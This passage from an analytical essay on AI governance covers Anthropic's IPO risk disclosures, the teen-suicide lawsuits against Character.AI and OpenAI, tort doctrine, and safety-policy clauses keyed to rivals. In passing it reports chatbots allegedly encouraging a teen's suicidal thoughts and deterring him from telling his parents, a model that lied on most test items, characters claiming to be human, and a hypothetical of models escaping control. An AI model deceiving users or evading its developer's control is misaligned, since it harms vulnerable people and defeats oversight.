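Anthropic could answer that it already tells the public a great deal. It publishes risk reports, test results for new models and economic scenarios. On 4 June 2026, three days after Anthropic confidentially sent the SEC its draft filing, its research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, the institute reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, and argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anyone who wants to understand the technology will learn more from such material than from the prospectus. But Anthropic mostly chooses the subjects and the timing, although some laws now require safety disclosures. A member of the public who relied on an incomplete report would also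 have a much weaker legal claim than a buyer of shares.

Others doubt that anyone reads risk factors. Anthropic's would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute, and Mowshowitz calls most of such filings boilerplate that no one will read. Few members of the public read this one, but within two days reporters and analysts had picked out the passages on weapons, blackmail and extinction and passed them on to millions of people. A long document can inform the public if specialists have a reason to search it, though they are more likely to notice a vivid phrase than an omission. Only someone with a register of 103 risks noticed that deskilling was missing.

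Critics were accusing Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are dangerous, before it filed the prospectus. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that they had long done so. Ortutay writes that the prospectus's combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. Yet Mowshowitz objects that the filing understates the danger, which would make it a poor advertisement of this kind. The State of AI, a news site, offers an explanation: talk of extinction used to have few consequences for Anthropic and set it apart from other companies, but it is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. In September, the British politician Darren Jones noted both the fears for humanity and the claims of "marketing hype" before share sales, and concluded that governments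 had to step in "either way", in a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Anthropic's warning to investors is certainly meant partly as legal cover. A shareholder who was warned about rogue models will struggle to claim later that the company hid the danger. But the warning protects Anthropic only against people who bought its shares. Anyone else harmed by a model can cite the same page against the company. Anthropic evidently knows this, since Chakravorti found it warning investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

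### One rule for every seller of shares

In the two-company disclosure game, a penalty for silence could make candour the better choice. Securities law imposes such a penalty on every company that offers shares to the American public, so a developer that complies loses no advantage to a rival bound by the same law. Another rival may soon offer shares too. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor about products that might "precipitate the collapse of civilization", and asked how the lawyers for Anthropic's and OpenAI's offerings would handle the subject.

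Anthropic's share offering makes it hard to argue that candour about large, uncertain dangers drives investors away. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day on 19 November at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

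The buyers' calm is not evidence that the danger is small. A share cannot fall below zero, so an investor would lose no more on Anthropic shares if humanity ended than if the company went bankrupt. Investors had also heard most of the warnings before and had chosen to take the risk in return for part of the profits. DMNews observes that nobody else got that choice, and that "nobody can buy out of the downside". Häggström's taxi analogy applies here too, with the investors who receive the prospectus as the taxi's owners.

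It is harder to say how much of the candour came from the rule. Anthropic had talked about these dangers for years without any legal duty to do so, and SpaceX, under the same rule, wrote far fewer pages about its risks, though it is a different business. OpenAI's prospectus will be a better test. The best evidence so far is the sentence Anthropic added on 2 November, which concerns the near future and refers to a threshold the company had defined in advance. A company that only wanted to reassure buyers would have left it out.

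The rule also has gaps. A developer that stays private does not have to publish a prospectus, and a very large company such as Alphabet can treat a danger from AI as small relative to the rest of its business. As a listed company, Anthropic must now revise its risk factors every year and report material changes each quarter. Requiring the same updates on harms to outsiders would not put any developer at a disadvantage to another, provided the law covered private companies too.

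## Chatbots and the deaths of young users: foreseeable harm in court

Parents whose teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot have to rely on tort law, the general law under which people claim compensation for wrongs done to them. They have no law written for them, as investors who buy shares because of a misleading prospectus do. Two American lawsuits, against Character.AI and OpenAI, test how far tort law makes a developer liable for harm it could have foreseen.

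### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as a teacher or a figure from a television series. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, downloaded it in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

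Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists her claims, including negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death. She also accused AI developers of launching systems without adequate safety features to gain a "competitive foothold".

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. According to Garcia, Google refused because of concerns about safety and fairness, and some of its employees worried that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. The two men left and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both men. If this account is right,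 Google's restraint did not keep such a product off the market for long, which fits the futility version of the argument from competition. But it also means that one competent developer had foreseen a danger of this kind before Character.AI existed.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output as speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes their motion, in which they pointed out that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, even where a minor had died. They also argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty towards him.

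In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model are expressive. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm.

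The ruling did not test whether the plaintiff's allegations were true, because a judge has to assume they are when deciding whether a case may proceed. The law professor Eric Goldman objected to the inference that Google knew the product was defective. A post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the court could not yet consider what Google had done to correct the problems after 2021.

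No jury heard the evidence in these cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported in January 2026 that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle several families' cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the settlements covered four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

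### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an online encyclopedia entry, they believe the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and dissuaded him from telling them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that nothing stopped the conversations.

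Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They say OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

The Raines' most serious allegation about competition is that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to get ahead of Google, squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present new AI products. In July 2024, The Washington Post had reported complaints about rushed testing. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

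If the allegation is true, the Raines can present the race with Google to a jury as OpenAI's motive, and OpenAI cannot use it as a defence. The Raines would still have to connect the missing weeks of testing with Adam's death. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so longer testing would have helped only if it had included such conversations.

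In its defence, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibited minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and all users from bypassing its safeguards.

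In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with about a dozen others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In August the court was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of these steps decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

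### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is the most general claim in tort law. The plaintiff has to prove four things, and foreseeability matters to each.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In Florida this duty arises when someone creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and is in a position to control it. The *Garcia* court held that releasing the app had done so, if the allegations were true.
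2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken against the risks it could foresee at the time.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain, but some make an exception where the defendant should have foreseen it.
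4. **Damage.** The victim suffered a harm that the law recognises, such as death or injury. The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but its extent does not, so a defendant cannot escape by showing that the victim was unusually frail.

OpenAI's strongest defense is on causation, because a jury may doubt that a boy with earlier suicidal thoughts would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. But his history does not settle the question, since a carelessly designed product can still harm a vulnerable person. OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard worked, while the plaintiffs could cite them as evidence that the danger was repeatedly detectable while the conversations continued.

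The terms-of-use argument is weaker. A company that knows teenagers use its product for homework can hardly call a 16-year-old's use unforeseeable, although a jury might still consider the breach of the terms when it divides the blame. Terms of use also don't bind people who never accepted them. In a separate federal case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. A judge refused to pause that case in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

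American courts sometimes decide whether a defendant breached its duty by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would have been expected to prevent. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent three deaths, which a court values at $10 million each. The test requires the safeguard because it would avert a loss of $30 million. A further safeguard that cost $20 million and prevented one more death would fail the test. The test considers only what the company could have known in advance. If the company had good reason to think that the first safeguard had a 10 per cent chance of working, the expected saving would be $3 million, less than its cost, and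 the company could leave it out without being negligent.

These figures do not include the harm a safeguard can do to users. A filter that ended every conversation about despair might protect some people but cut others off from the only place where they felt able to talk. This is a fair objection to the Raines' comparison with copyright, since a copied song is much easier to recognise than a person in danger. But it would not excuse a company that never tried to find out which response works best.

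### Suing over the product

In a product liability claim, the court examines the product instead of the company's conduct. Liability is strict, but the victim still has to prove that a defect caused the harm. The difference from negligence is often small, because many American courts decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was reasonably available. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this area as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state.

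They also observed that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. The *Garcia* ruling a year later went further. Courts had refused to apply product liability to the ideas in video games, but a Florida court had applied it to the ride-hailing company Lyft over an app design that allegedly distracted a driver. The *Garcia* judge followed the Lyft decision and treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to check ages or the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions.

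That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. Garcia complained, among other things, that the characters had human mannerisms, including stuttering and insisting that they were real people. The company chose to build chatbots that talk this way, so the mannerisms are a matter of design, but users encounter them only as words. Future defendants will probably argue over this point.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes the doubt by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims do not have to prove fault, and medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. A frontier developer can be liable when another company builds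 the developer's defective model into a product. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability, though a victim's own fault can reduce it.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough for the claimant to show that a defect is likely. In most countries a company still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A separate AI Liability Directive would have set rules for fault-based claims, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

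In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes that courts help American victims in a similar way by adopting a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Outsiders can rarely find such evidence in a model's training.

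Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers negligence to general strict liability, partly because it better accounts for benefits that the developer does not capture. Suppose a model brings society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer receives $20 million, and causes $30 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, although society would be $70 million better off with it. Under negligence, however, the victims would bear the $30 million in losses themselves.

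### "Our rivals do no more"

A developer accused of carelessness may argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone else's. An American court rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, but the tugs' owner still lost. Learned Hand wrote in the court's opinion that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

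Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved, and conclude that courts look for reasonable practice rather than common practice. A developer's argument that it is unfair to hold it to a standard its rivals ignore therefore fails in court. The rivals' carelessness may be a reason to sue them too, but it does not lower the standard of care.

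Industry practice still counts as evidence, and it tends to hurt a company that falls behind. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as a strong sign of negligence. Kierans and colleagues therefore argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, already have legal force. If one frontier developer runs affordable tests of its models in long conversations with simulated vulnerable users, a rival that skips such tests will find it harder to persuade a jury that they were impractical. A careful company can thus raise the standard for the others without their agreement.

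The standards' force for frontier models is uncertain because there are very few rulings and most cases settle. A written standard can also be vague enough for almost any company to meet. *The T.J. Hooper* concerned a device that any shipowner could buy, and judges will find it harder to decide that a whole industry should have adopted a safeguard that nobody has yet shown to work.

### When the defendant has no money

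Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were only part of its problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites court papers showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

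The auction took place at the start of December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

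Under the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the new owner can run the same app without taking on the old company's lawsuits, and the people who sued will have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The bids total a little over $52 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, and the bankruptcy adds further costs.

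Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy generally come first, and ordinary creditors, including most injured people, share what remains. Suppose a sale raises $50 million, of which $30 million goes to secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. If the ordinary creditors are owed $80 million in total, the remaining $20 million gives them 25 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $10 million judgment gets $2.5 million.

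People who have been harmed but have not yet sued are in a weaker position. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company planned to inform users through blog posts and links in the app rather than by mail, so some could miss the deadline to file a claim. The states had more influence. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which their attorneys general accused the company of marketing the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The attorneys general insisted that any sale address child safety and privacy. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

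The families who settled in January had at least one defendant that could pay, since Google was a party to the agreement. A victim of a small developer with no rich partner would not have that assurance. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help with ordinary claims.

Neither insurance nor wealth solves the problem for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 billion plans to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if spending $500 million would remove the danger. The largest frontier developers are worth far more and so have more to lose, but their losses are still limited to what they are worth.

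### Misuse and harms without a plaintiff

It can also be harder to hold a developer liable when a stranger used its model to commit a crime. If a fraudster uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never discover that AI was involved. A victim who does find out has to show that the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the companies' own warnings about misuse to support such claims, but note that courts have sometimes shielded gun makers from liability for crimes that were entirely foreseeable. States could also differ in how they treat AI developers.

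Some harms have no suitable plaintiff, such as the news becoming less trustworthy or employers no longer creating junior posts. When a loss is spread thinly over millions of people, no single claim is worth a lawyer's time. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation but cannot replace it.

Ramakrishnan goes further and calls reliance on liability alone "in certain respects perverse", because the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. In *Garcia*, for example, the evidence that Google knew of the danger included its own employees' concerns and research. A company that had never investigated would have left no such record. Courts can reduce the temptation to avoid investigating by treating that failure as careless in itself, but a plaintiff will struggle to prove what an omitted test would have found. Ramakrishnan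 therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks properly before any harm occurs.

### What OpenAI disclosed about users in crisis

Developers sometimes disclose problems despite the risk of litigation. On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis each week. The numbers of people below are based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had announced that month, and the groups may overlap.

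| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in distress. OpenAI's figures on conversations with users in crisis therefore do not show that ChatGPT causes crises. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that its estimates might change. It did not say how many of these users were minors, or how many felt better or worse afterwards.

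After these estimates, it is nevertheless very hard for any developer of a popular chatbot to argue that such users are unforeseeable. The estimates also change how precautions should be weighed. Spread over 800 million users, the $5 million safeguard would cost less than one cent per person a year, but a filter that wrongly interrupted one user in a thousand would affect 800,000 people.

OpenAI published the figures alongside a description of improvements to its GPT-5 model, made in consultation with more than 170 mental health clinicians. In a deliberately difficult set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The publication gave useful information about a whole population of users, which no court case could have supplied, but it came almost three years after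 the launch of ChatGPT and seventeen months after that of GPT-4o. Garcia told the court that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known its dangers. A parent deciding in 2024 whether to let a child use ChatGPT had no such figures.

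## Safety policies that may loosen when rivals do less

In a safety framework, a developer publishes in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires, whereas a court examines its precautions only after someone has been harmed. METR, an evaluation organisation, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several frameworks now make the argument from competition part of written policy, through clauses that allow a company to do less if a rival does less.

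### What a framework promises

Most frameworks centre on if-then promises. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, and promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger. For a model at the next rating, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Safeguards typically include filters that block dangerous requests. They also include security against theft, because a thief who copied the model could run it without the filters.

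METR compared twelve safety frameworks in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve also allowed for later changes to the framework.

The developer therefore writes the promise, judges whether its own model has met the condition, and can rewrite the promise later. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives two examples of developers using this discretion without relying on a clause about competitors. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the rule did not apply because the model was for programming. In February 2026 OpenAI rated a coding model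 High for cybersecurity, then acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

### How rivals entered the texts

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at GovAI, a London AI governance non-profit, examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. They found open or implied references to competitors' models in at least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six frameworks consider marginal risk, and their wording allows a company to use a rival's model as the baseline.

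Meta's policy refers to rivals indirectly. A Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test could exempt two equally dangerous models, because the scenario could occur with either one. Parfit's two gunmen might try the same excuse, each saying that the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

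The other three leading developers added or widened their references to rivals over time.

| | First version | Version that brought rivals in | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: may lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | July 2026: promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
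| OpenAI | December 2023: no such clause | April 2025: may adjust safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones | September 2026: still applying the framework, but rewriting it |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no such clause | February 2025: adoption of its protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones | September 2025: drops that line, but may lower security if similar public models have weaker security |

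Google DeepMind retreated only partly. In the September 2025 version of its safety policy, which METR listed as current that December, the company still wrote that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025), but its conditions are the strictest of the three. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed such a system without comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023. Two weeks after the announcement,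 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old thresholds to rate the company's newest model.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic had made the best-known promise. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

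On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a two-part policy. One part lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other gives recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Both parts remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

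The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for models that can do or greatly speed up the work of AI researchers. It recommends that any developer of such a model be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal and misuse it. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious research projects on that kind of security. For less advanced dangers, such as helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain its existing protections and also expects to meet the industry standard.

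An appendix on delay applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Acceleration counts as dramatic if AI advances as far in one year as it otherwise would in two, and AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a major cause. For example, if effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) to qualify.

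- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
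- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against even one careless competitor. In the race model, a leader takes large risks in this situation, which is also when the public would most want such a promise. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom it already had without any policy.

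In November Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its own test for dramatic acceleration. If it does, the strength of its obligation to delay will depend partly on what its competitors are doing.

### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It relies on the sacrifice version of the argument from competition, which holds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had caused the company to fall behind any competitor.

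Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have required a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated research, while admitting that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

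Karnofsky's point deserves more attention than Kaplan's because it concerns the duty to explain. If a promise means that honest test results have serious consequences for the developer, it may lead to fewer honest results. But that could be a reason to have someone else do the testing rather than to drop the promise, just as we keep speed limits even though drivers would misreport their own speeds.

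In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises. The answer depends partly on which text people had read. The policy had included the clause about careless rivals since October 2024, so the promise was less firm than its summary suggested. Anthropic also overlooks that clause when it now describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

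Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the companies for the race. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that they spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, a company that lobbied against binding rules cannot excuse loosening its own policy by pointing out that its rivals are not bound. This criticism is harder to make against Anthropic, which endorsed California's law on frontier AI, although Gallagher complains that it then used a separate and much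 thinner document to comply with that law.

The criticism reached its widest audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning the world against it, and the organisers cited the February change as evidence. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark had signed. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so the group probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do.

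A serious defence of the change is that, if Anthropic no longer expected to keep its promise, leaving it in place would have misled everyone who relied on it, including governments deciding whether to legislate. This justifies announcing the change, but it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the whole promise. Anthropic could have kept a smaller one that did not depend on rivals, such as a fixed two-month delay for any model whose risks it could not show to be contained.

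Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. If it uses that comparison as part of its justification for going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic has thus accepted a stronger duty to explain its decisions while weakening its duty of precaution, which is roughly what one would expect from the argument from competition. This change leaves the public worse off unless somebody with the power to act reads the reports.

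### Does matching a careless rival add little risk?

Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was already careless, on the grounds that the extra risk from its own models would then be "small". Whether the extra risk is small depends on the kind of harm.

Some harms happen by accident, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or deepens a user's delusions. Suppose firm A is careful and has 100 million users, while firm B is careless and has 10 million.

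| | Users | Accidents per million users | Accidents now | Accidents if A relaxes to B's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 million | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| Firm B | 10 million | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 30 | 110 |

Accidents have nearly quadrupled, even though A has only done what B was already doing. B's carelessness never affected A's customers, so A's safeguards were preventing 80 accidents regardless of what B did. The clause is therefore poorly suited to harms like those in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

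Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If B's model will help a gang write a computer virus, the gang can use it, and A's refusal may prevent nothing. This is the strongest argument for the competitor clauses, but Williams and colleagues show that it holds only if the gang knows B's model will help, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models rather than B's alone. They consider the last condition unlikely to be met because models have different strengths. One might be better at finding a flaw in a bank's software, for example, and the other at exploiting it. Clark's account of GPT-2 also suggests that many would-be criminals are not determined enough to try other models.

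A second careless company increases the risk that a model will escape its developer's control and cause a disaster. If two companies' models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent. Escaped models could also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

Even small increases in risk add up when each company measures its own against the latest state of the industry. Suppose five companies in turn relax their safeguards, and each raises the total risk by 10 per cent. Each company considers its own increase small, but together they have raised the risk by 61 per cent (1.1 to the power 5 is about 1.61). Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog that fails to notice the water heating. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the rest follow at once. OpenAI's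 condition that it must stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far it can loosen its safeguards, but that limit still depends on how protective the least careful company is.

The competitor clauses compare a developer's risk with what rivals are doing at the time. A fixed baseline would expose a gradual rise. If five companies in turn each added 10 per cent to the previous company's level of risk, the fifth would have to report a rise of 61 per cent instead of 10. Developers already use fixed baselines elsewhere. OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

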